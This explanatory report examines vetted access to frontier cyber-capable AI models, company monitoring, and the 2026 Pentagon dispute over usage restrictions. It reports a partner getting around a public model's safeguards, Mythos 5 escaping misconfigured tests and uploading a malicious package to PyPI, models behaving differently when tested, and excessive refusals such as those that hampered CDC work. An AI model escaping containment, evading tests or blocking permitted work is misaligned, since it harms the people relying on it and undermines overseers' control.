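In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual filters and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. An earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers complained about its persistent refusals.

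Daybreak Blue may still be useful despite these figures, because OpenAI chose requests that most security teams rarely make, and Blue members mainly want help with everyday defence. But for the most dangerous work, removing the filters made almost no difference, and members needed a model with different training.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many ordinary defenders had also faced high refusal rates from frontier models, as developers tried to help them without helping criminals. Neither OpenAI's test nor the Axios article shows how many refusals were mistakes, because some of the blocked requests may have warranted refusal. Anthropic warns approved members that they may still be blocked from doing work their tier allows.

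Relaxed safeguards on one model may not carry over to a newer one. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but face the same safeguards as the public on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Daybreak Red members get relaxed safeguards on Astra, and even they need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most advanced security model.

### Conditions and monitoring

Anthropic bans some activities at every level, including extortion, election interference, attacks that make a service unavailable, and mass destruction of data. OpenAI limits members to systems they own or have permission to test. Both companies also limit how members can pass the model's abilities on to others. Anthropic members need separate approval for each security service they want to provide to clients using their access, and can lose their place for going ahead without it. OpenAI bars Daybreak members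 from using their access in products for customers, and directs firms that want to do so to a partner programme.

To check compliance, Anthropic normally keeps a record of members' requests and the model's answers. Automated systems flag suspicious activity for employees to review. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's customers use Claude, does not support this human review, so most of its customers cannot yet join the programme that way. Anthropic makes an exception for some organisations that it has already exempted from having their data kept, so some of the most closely vetted users are monitored less closely than others.

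Members must also protect their accounts, since anyone who stole one would get its privileges. At the Red Team level, Anthropic requires background checks, company-controlled devices, and login methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords). If an organisation exceeds its allowed number of users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

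A company can monitor what a user asks for, but it often cannot tell from this whether the user had permission. Anthropic asks some red teams to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance, but this depends on their honesty. OpenAI says on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its identity and use checks add to its other safeguards and will not stop all misuse.

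### Refusal, withdrawal and appeal

In October 2026, Anthropic's verification page listed its main reasons for turning organisations down: their main business fell outside defence, or Anthropic could not confirm who they were. The company also considered local laws, the risk that someone would divert the model's abilities, and the risk that a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It was more cautious about firms that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A later version of the page omits this list but still allows government red teams to apply.

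OpenAI seems more willing to serve such customers, since its announcement lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. A contractor that helps the police investigate computer crime might therefore get access from one company but not the other. Neither decision would necessarily be wrong, but the contractor's tools would depend on each company's view of the police.

Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can keep using its public models and any lower tier they qualify for. They can apply again after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if they have better evidence. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its page describes no appeal to a separate team at Anthropic or to anyone outside the company.

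OpenAI tells members to contact its support staff if it blocks a clearly defensive request. Support staff cannot always help people who are refused access. In the forum post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant described passing the identity check but still being told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Support staff replied that they could not identify the problem or escalate the case. This is only one person's report, and the cause may have been a software fault, but applicants who cannot learn why they were refused cannot correct a mistake.

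OpenAI announced how many organisations it had approved, but not how many it had rejected. Neither company's programme page gives the number of refusals, removals or reversed decisions. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how often the vetting goes wrong, or whether a 2,000-member programme admits nearly everyone who asks or only a small fraction.

Customers can also lose access without breaking any rule, as happened when Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 for everyone after the US government's order in June. Some early partners, including the industrial security company Dragos, kept Mythos Preview throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. An organisation that relies on a restricted model for its defences has to plan for losing it suddenly.

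### Governments and banks that asked for Mythos

Foreign governments and banks began asking for access to Mythos soon after Anthropic announced it. The first group of partners included only one bank, JPMorganChase. In late April, Theurer, an official at Germany's central bank, told Reuters that European governments should make an official request to the company, "or rather the United States" (*EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026). Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries also demanded access, according to The Next Web.

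Japan asked Washington for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its three largest banks met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in May, and the Japanese government supported their request, as *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported. On 13 May a source told Reuters that the banks would have the model by around the end of the month (*Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026). Several US banks already had it.

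The European Union waited longest. In May a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access to Anthropic's model and had not succeeded, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be given access. Anthropic declined to appear at a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. At about the same time, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, IAPP reported.

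Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA a place in Glasswing at the end of May, which would make ENISA the first EU body to use Mythos. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that ENISA and NATO had received access. But ENISA did not have a working model until September.

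| Who asked or received access | Outcome | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| US banks | JPMorganChase in the first group, several others by mid-May | None to about five weeks |
| Japan's three largest banks | Expected access around the end of May | About seven weeks, if the forecast was right |
| NATO | Reported access in June | About eight weeks |
| ENISA | Testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, without the newer Mythos 5.1 | Five months |
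| UK AI Security Institute | Among the first bodies outside the US to test the original Mythos; had not received Mythos 5.1 by September | Short for the original |

The waits in the table run from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. They don't fairly measure how quickly the company acted, because each body may have requested access at a different time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes ENISA's delay to long negotiations over the type and scope of access, and to US restrictions that came into force during the talks. Even after the US government lifted its June order, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence.

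Still, the delay was not inevitable. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. OpenAI had also warned about Astra's cyber abilities. By then the EU had new powers under its AI Act to examine such models. These may have influenced both companies, but the Commission did not say whether they had.

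### Exclusion by country and ownership

Some companies cannot get access because of who owns them, however careful they are. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in countries where it does not offer its products, such as China. The rule applies wherever the company operates. A software firm in Singapore would lose access to Claude if a Chinese parent owned 60% of it, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. Anthropic argued that the laws of such countries could force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

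Anthropic looks at ownership as well as location because it is concerned about compelled access. A parent company could pass on what its subsidiary learned, and a government that controlled the parent could demand that information. But the rule treats every such subsidiary as an equal risk, so the firm in Singapore would have to change its owners to gain access, even if it improved its security or accepted closer monitoring.

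The Cyber Verification Program uses a broader test, in which Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk of compelled access. Anthropic can therefore turn down organisations from a country without banning the country by name. This lets it judge individual cases, but makes the outcome harder for applicants from that country to predict. US government orders can also exclude people by nationality, as the June order did with Anthropic's foreign employees.

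### Account bans and reports to the police

Most people who use AI never apply for trusted access, and the strongest penalty a company can impose on them is a ban. If a company thinks a user might hurt someone, it also has to decide whether to tell the police.

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia after its systems flagged messages about gun violence. Employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but the company decided that the messages did not show an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its test for a referral. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It later told the Canadian government that it had changed its referral rules and would report the same account today. It had also discovered that the ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT, because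 the shooter had a second account.

OpenAI's original decision looks much worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Many people describe violence to a chatbot because they are writing fiction, or are angry or frightened, and reporting them all would send the police to many harmless people. A lower threshold for reporting would catch more killers, but it would also cause more false alarms and reduce privacy. Police forces and doctors face similar choices, but they usually work under laws that set out when they must act. OpenAI wrote its own test, and nobody outside the company reviewed how it was applied until people had died.

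The two companies' pages on their cyber programmes give no criteria for reporting a member to the police. Members know they could lose access for misusing a model, but not which breaches of contract the companies would report as crimes.

### Failures of access control and the November pause

Restricting a powerful model does less good if the public version can do the same things. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026), the US government issued its June order after a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, got around those safeguards and gained Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the techniques were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

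If the government was right, anyone who learned the technique could have obtained roughly what Glasswing's members had waited months for. A week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic itself had warned that it had not yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. Anthropic's defence may be accurate, but it is not very reassuring, because it implies that vetting would have failed at several companies.

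Vetting customers also doesn't control what a model does inside the company. In September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of downloadable code. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 the same week.

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause appears to leave Anthropic free to give new models to vetted users. If it does, a place in one of its programmes for vetted users will be worth more, because the public will not have even a weaker version of the same model. Anthropic will also decide when the filters are good enough to end the pause.

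### Whether early access fixed software

The companies say they restrict access mainly to give defenders time, so the best measure of success is how many flaws defenders repair before attackers have similar tools. There is good evidence that defenders have repaired some. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and several in Linux that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a computer. Developers had fixed all of them by the time Anthropic announced Glasswing. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, which Google then fixed.

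These cases show that the models find real flaws that people had missed for years. But Anthropic and OpenAI found the flaws themselves, and could have done so without giving anyone else access to the models, so the cases provide little evidence of how much the outside partners achieved.

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many they had fixed, but it said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the slowest part of the work. A model can scan a large program in hours, while the volunteers who maintain it may need weeks to confirm a report and write a fix that does not break something else.

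By June, according to OpenAI, human reviewers had marked as fixed more than 70,000 findings from Codex Security, its tool for scanning code. The tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Because OpenAI did not restrict Codex Security the way it restricts its specialised cyber models, the number of fixes is better evidence that AI helps people repair software than that restricting the best models helps them do so.

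All these figures come from the companies that sell the models. Nobody has published a comparison with what defenders would have fixed without early access, and it would be hard to make one. At most, the evidence shows that early access led to some important repairs and left a large backlog.

### Time for defenders and advantage for the chosen

The main argument for restricting access is that giving attackers and defenders a powerful new tool on the same day would probably help attackers first, because an attacker needs only one serious flaw while a defender has to fix them all. Giving defenders access earlier gives them a chance to fix the worst flaws. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. OpenAI described a similar "defender's window".

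Organisations outside the programmes also benefit. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer, even if it has never used Mythos. This is a good reason to admit companies with widely used software first, even though they are already rich and well defended.

The benefit does not extend to software that only one organisation uses. Many banks run old systems that they built or modified themselves, which an update from Microsoft will not repair. Theurer complained that banks without the model could not test which of their weaknesses it would find, as it-daily's *Banks worried* reported. The European Central Bank acknowledged that euro-area banks lacked access, according to Startmag, while Elderson, an ECB official, urged banks to treat flaws they had once considered minor as urgent.

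Repairs can put organisations that are slow to install them at greater risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the update fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed it. A small water company that takes three months to update its computers may be worse off during that time than if nobody had found the flaw. This happens with every security update, but a model that finds thousands of flaws at once makes it much more common.

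The choice of partners also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also need access to the best models. According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI launches Project Glasswing rival, Daybreak* (2026), CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners and later worked with OpenAI, as did Cisco, IBM and several large consulting firms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* counted 16 major security vendors among OpenAI's partners in August. A small rival that is just as skilled could lose customers because it got the same model six months later.

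Paul Timmers, a professor and former European Commission official, told The Parliament Magazine that selective distribution creates a "bottleneck" and could affect Europe's control over its own technology. His criticism was fairest in the spring, when Anthropic had chosen about 50 partners and most other organisations had no way to apply. Since October, individual researchers in eligible countries have been able to apply for Defense Access for the price of a subscription, and OpenAI has promised large subsidies to small defenders.

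Wider access has weakened the objection but not removed it, because the companies tend to extend access to older models while keeping the newest for fewer people. ENISA received Mythos 5 when Mythos 5.1 was already out, and Daybreak Blue members have the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as the public. This seems reasonable if the newest model is more dangerous and the delay is short. A few weeks' delay while a company checks its safeguards would do most defenders little harm, but a five-month delay is harder to justify because it could use up most of the head start that restricting the model was supposed to provide.

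## What an AI seller can forbid a government customer

Like other customers, a government that buys a frontier model normally accepts the seller's usage policy as part of the contract. The seller can therefore forbid a defence ministry to use the model for purposes that the law allows.

In July 2025, the Pentagon made awards worth up to $200 million each to four companies with such policies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, the companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI also joined the General Services Administration's catalogue, which let every federal agency buy its products.

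### A looser policy for defence users

Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's sanctions made many of the company's terms public. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August. From March 2025, the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. It accessed them through other companies' platforms, and those companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

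The policy for these users was looser than the one for the public. By January 2026 it allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

The department did not treat these bans as a danger at first, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans.

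### The "any lawful use" clause

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a general rule on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not reliably do what its makers intend.

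Zvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts* called "all lawful use" highly unusual contract language. The General Services Administration (GSA) considered a similar clause for civilian agencies. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, the clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, but did not define that phrase. GSA's advance notice of its June 2026 contract update did not list the clause, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

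An "any lawful use" clause leaves the law as the only limit on how the customer uses the model. Suppose an agency wants to use a model to combine location data it bought from phone app makers. Under a usage policy that bans mass surveillance, the agency has to ask whether both the law and the seller allow this. Under an "any lawful use" clause, it has to ask only about the law, and its own lawyers answer that question first. Some of the rules they consult are the department's own policies, which the secretary can rewrite.

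### Anthropic's reasons for its two restrictions

Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mainly technical. Its training and testing had convinced it that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and a mistake could kill people. On 15 January Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the proposed limits in an email to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war negotiating for the department. He wrote that the limits came from understanding how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* quoted an Anthropic statement that using current models for such warfare would endanger American troops and civilians.

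An objection of this kind may stop applying as models improve. It resembles a manufacturer's warning about how much a helicopter can safely lift, which an army can check by testing the helicopter. The department could likewise test whether Claude distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough. But if the department's and Anthropic's tests gave different results, the contract would still give Anthropic's view priority.

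Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, because it thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company's main point was that AI allows surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". An agency may be able to obtain many scraps of information about a person lawfully, and a model can piece them together for millions of people, which nobody had time to do in the past.

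Anthropic may be right that the law has fallen behind, but knowing how Claude works gives the company no special authority to judge what a government should be allowed to do. Anthropic also had a reason of its own to keep the limits, since dropping them would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had set it up. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

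### What the seller can enforce

A seller might enforce a restriction by writing contract terms, training the model to refuse, monitoring use and shutting the model off, or withholding the next model. The district court made findings about all four methods in Anthropic's case. The technical findings rest largely on declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector. The government had the models on its own systems and could have contradicted the declarations, but it offered no evidence against them.

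The judge called Anthropic's defence policy "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to build files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak, a lawsuit or a contractor.

Asking about a particular use could also cause trouble. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation while talking to a software contractor. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified no attempt by anyone at the company to stop the use. Michael still cited the episode when he recommended treating Anthropic as a risk. A seller has to rely heavily on its customer's honesty if it cannot see how the customer uses a model and angers the customer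 by asking.

A seller can train a model to refuse certain requests, and this works without monitoring because the training is part of the model wherever it runs. If Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse certain requests, it would still refuse them on a classified network that no Anthropic employee could reach. But the department and its cloud providers test each model before they approve it, using prompts that imitate real tasks, and the department can reject a model that refuses too much. Training is also imprecise. A model can learn to refuse to pick targets, but it may have no way to determine whether the names on a list belong to Americans or whether a court has approved the search.

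The department eventually based its case on the fear that Anthropic might exercise this control secretly, by altering a future model's behaviour before delivery to suit the company's moral views. The judge found that the government had produced no evidence that its testing would miss such a change, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Tests could still miss a hidden change, since some models can recognise a test and behave differently, but the department would face the same problem with OpenAI's or Google's models.

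**Live monitoring and shut-off.** Anthropic could not monitor the use of Claude Gov in real time. A safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores, and the safeguard could not block anything. Once the department had deployed a model, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it.

Michael had told the court the opposite on 17 March, when he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the Washington appeals court that later upheld one of the sanctions, also asked whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

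**Withholding the next model.** Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one completely, rather than update it as other companies update software, and the department decides when to install the replacement. If a seller stops supplying models, its customer therefore keeps one that still works but falls further behind each month. This could be a serious loss for a department that wants every new model within 30 days.

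The months after the ban suggest that Anthropic's best source of bargaining power was having a model that the government could not easily get elsewhere. In February, President Trump had written that the government didn't need or want Anthropic's technology. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, the company and senior White House officials discussed working together, although the two restrictions had not changed. News reports cited by the court described the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use the model. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) also linked the reopened talks to the company's technical announcements.

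### Refusals at the CDC and Starlink in Ukraine

A seller has more control when it runs the service itself. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. That version has filters that can intervene during use, trained behavior, and a stricter usage policy. The court did not describe the prompts, but a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs, and those questions can resemble a weapon maker's.

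The CDC had bought a product with safeguards for the general public, and for a time those safeguards got in the way of its work. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have decided to forbid the CDC anything, and when the company learned of the problem, it worked with the government and its partners to let the agency do its job. The government's lawyers later cited the incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The judge found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits malicious or even careless, or that it disliked the solution. Safeguards like these give a company power over a government, even when the company uses it by accident, but the company can also correct the mistake quickly.

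Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, allows much more direct control. Ukraine's forces came to depend on it after Russia's invasion in 2022. That September, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had ordered working coverage switched off, but later corrected this to say that the area had no coverage at the time. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

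Every Starlink connection passes through SpaceX's network, so the company could decide where the service worked during a military operation. Ukraine had no comparable network to switch to. Hegseth's department said it feared something similar from Anthropic, but Anthropic could not have intervened this way because its model was static and ran on someone else's computers.

### The terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

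OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work on the day the government banned Anthropic, and published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's agreement followed in late April. The Information, a technology news site, reported its wording, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post.

| Company | Permitted use | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Safety filters |
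|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Uses that its defence policy did not ban | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic could not see prompts or intervene |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans | Model may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs and updates them |
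| Google, as reported | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

OpenAI has described its deal as having more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. This is probably true of the technical controls. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, with filters that the company can update, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the government. OpenAI agreed to permit broader use than Anthropic did, but kept more ability to detect and block misuse.

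OpenAI's contract language is weaker. The model may not direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons but requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Decoder noted a similar difference in the companies' stated principles. Anthropic asked for human "oversight" of such weapons, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of human "responsibility", which officials can assign after a weapon has fired.

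OpenAI argues that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon because such a weapon would need a model on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its signal, but less convincing for a weapon with a working data link to the cloud.

The company also argues that later rule changes would not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. This could matter because in June President Trump told Hegseth to issue an updated directive within 90 days.

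On surveillance, the first version of OpenAI's contract banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The Intercept (2026) reported that Altman negotiated additions after widespread criticism. The additions, dated 2 March, ban deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This covers much of what had worried Anthropic. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Because the text uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", it may still allow an agency to collect information about Americans while looking for something else.

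Google appears to have kept the least control. Its contract reportedly "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If the reported text is accurate, his criticism is fair, because "should not be used for" reads more like advice than a ban, and Google must help change the filters that might have enforced it.

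A company that agrees to any lawful use of its general model can still refuse to build a particular weapon. Google, for example, left a Pentagon competition to build swarms of voice-controlled drones in February after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported.

xAI accepted terms similar to Google's, as did OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Fortune (2026). "Similar" could cover a lot, because OpenAI's and Google's terms differ on who controls the filters. Outsiders have had to piece these agreements together from company posts, leaks and litigation. The Intercept sued to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as described by Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

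In May 2026 the department extended the approach to eight companies: SpaceX (which had taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All agreed to provide AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, gives preventing "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, as an aim of the wider system officials were building.

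### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the principle from contract terms to technical control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. They must ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their personnel depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, extends the prior approval requirement to disabling and degrading a system.

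The rule applies to what a company can do, whatever it intends. It clearly covers a remote off switch, but it probably does not cover a refusal that the government knew about when it approved the model, because the company would not be changing anything afterwards. It also does not oblige a company to supply its next model. To guard against a company withholding one, the president told agencies to revise their purchasing within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers.

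On the district court's findings, Claude Gov already met the technical demand, since Anthropic could not touch a model after delivery. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with that demand, because OpenAI runs the filters and can update them at its own discretion, so it can presumably block a request that a soldier needs answered. The memorandum has no exception for safety filters. The department could approve each change in advance or take over the filters itself, but either step would reduce the control that OpenAI presented as the main protection in its deal.

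As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations summed up the demand as "no kill switches", backed by the threat of losing the contract. That threat is weaker when the government badly needs the model, and the waivers suggest that the White House expected such cases.

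### The charge that Anthropic wanted a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The charge came with insults, such as "arrogance and betrayal", but there is a serious argument behind it. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and the Congress, which makes the laws, but they did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him. If a supplier can forbid a lawful use of a tool that soldiers rely on, some military choices depend on a person who answers to investors and a board.

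A supplier's right to set terms does not depend on what it forbids. The same right would cover a company that let the army use its model for anything except defending a particular ally, though someone who welcomes Anthropic's two restrictions might feel differently about that exception.

Anthropic replies that it was only declining to sell. Amodei accepted in a public statement that the department makes military decisions, and added that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The company's lawyer argued at the appeals court that a government dissatisfied with the model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Unlike a veto, a refusal to sell leaves the government free to do the same thing without that company's product.

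Whether a supplier's refusal amounts to a veto depends largely on how many other suppliers there are. Those who accuse Anthropic of holding a veto assume that the military cannot replace Claude in time, while Anthropic assumes that it can. Valinsky reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network, though TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* counted it among a few. Either way, the department could not have switched immediately, and Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change even as they banned Anthropic. During such a period, a supplier's refusal could work much like a veto if the supplier had the technical means to enforce it.

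Hegseth seemed unsure how easily the department could replace Claude. On 24 February he told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", none of whom would ever hold a veto over the department. If he did have those alternatives, Anthropic could not hold a veto either. But at the same meeting he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. That threat makes sense mainly if Claude was hard to replace.

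The May agreements made Anthropic's reply stronger, though the military has less choice than the list of eight companies suggests. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide much of the cloud computing that models run on. Reflection had not yet released a model. Nvidia offers open models, which leave the seller with very little control. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are the clearest alternatives to Anthropic at the frontier. Three alternatives are still enough to stop any one company from deciding what the military can do, unless that company has a model the others cannot match.

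Sellers would have more power to forbid a use if all the frontier developers insisted on the same ban. OpenAI wrote that several other companies generally shared its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If they had all written Anthropic's restrictions into their contracts and refused to remove them, the department would have had to rely on open models or build its own. Together, the companies would have made a rule for the military without a vote in Congress. Competition made this unlikely, because each company knew that a rival might accept the department's clause.

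### The December meeting

The best evidence for the veto charge is Michael's account of a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. In his March declaration, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of Anthropic's restrictions. He had earlier described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain".

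The judge, however, read the same account as an offer by Anthropic to relax its own rules. She found no evidence that it had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. The account is also one negotiator's recollection, which he gave the court more than three months after the meeting.

Even if Michael remembered the conversation accurately, both readings have some merit. A ban with possible exceptions is more generous than a ban without them. But commanders can plan around a fixed ban, whereas an officer who has to phone for an exception might be left waiting during an attack while an executive decides. The executive would also have to judge the operation quickly, perhaps without being allowed to see the classified details.

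Anthropic could not have enforced the arrangement, however. If the department had gone ahead without calling, it would have broken a contract, but no one at Anthropic could have stopped the operation, and the company might never have found out. Claude Gov would have kept running unless its training led it to refuse. The two sides could have avoided most of the problem by writing agreed exceptions, such as shooting down incoming missiles, into the contract in advance.

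## Government sanctions against a seller that refuses, and what the courts decided

A government that dislikes a seller's terms can buy from someone else, but the Trump administration went much further with Anthropic. Between 24 February and early March 2026, it threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, told military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, and excluded the company from military supply chains under two laws. A court in California later struck down most of these measures, but a court in Washington upheld an exclusion that still applies.

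### From the ultimatum to the designations

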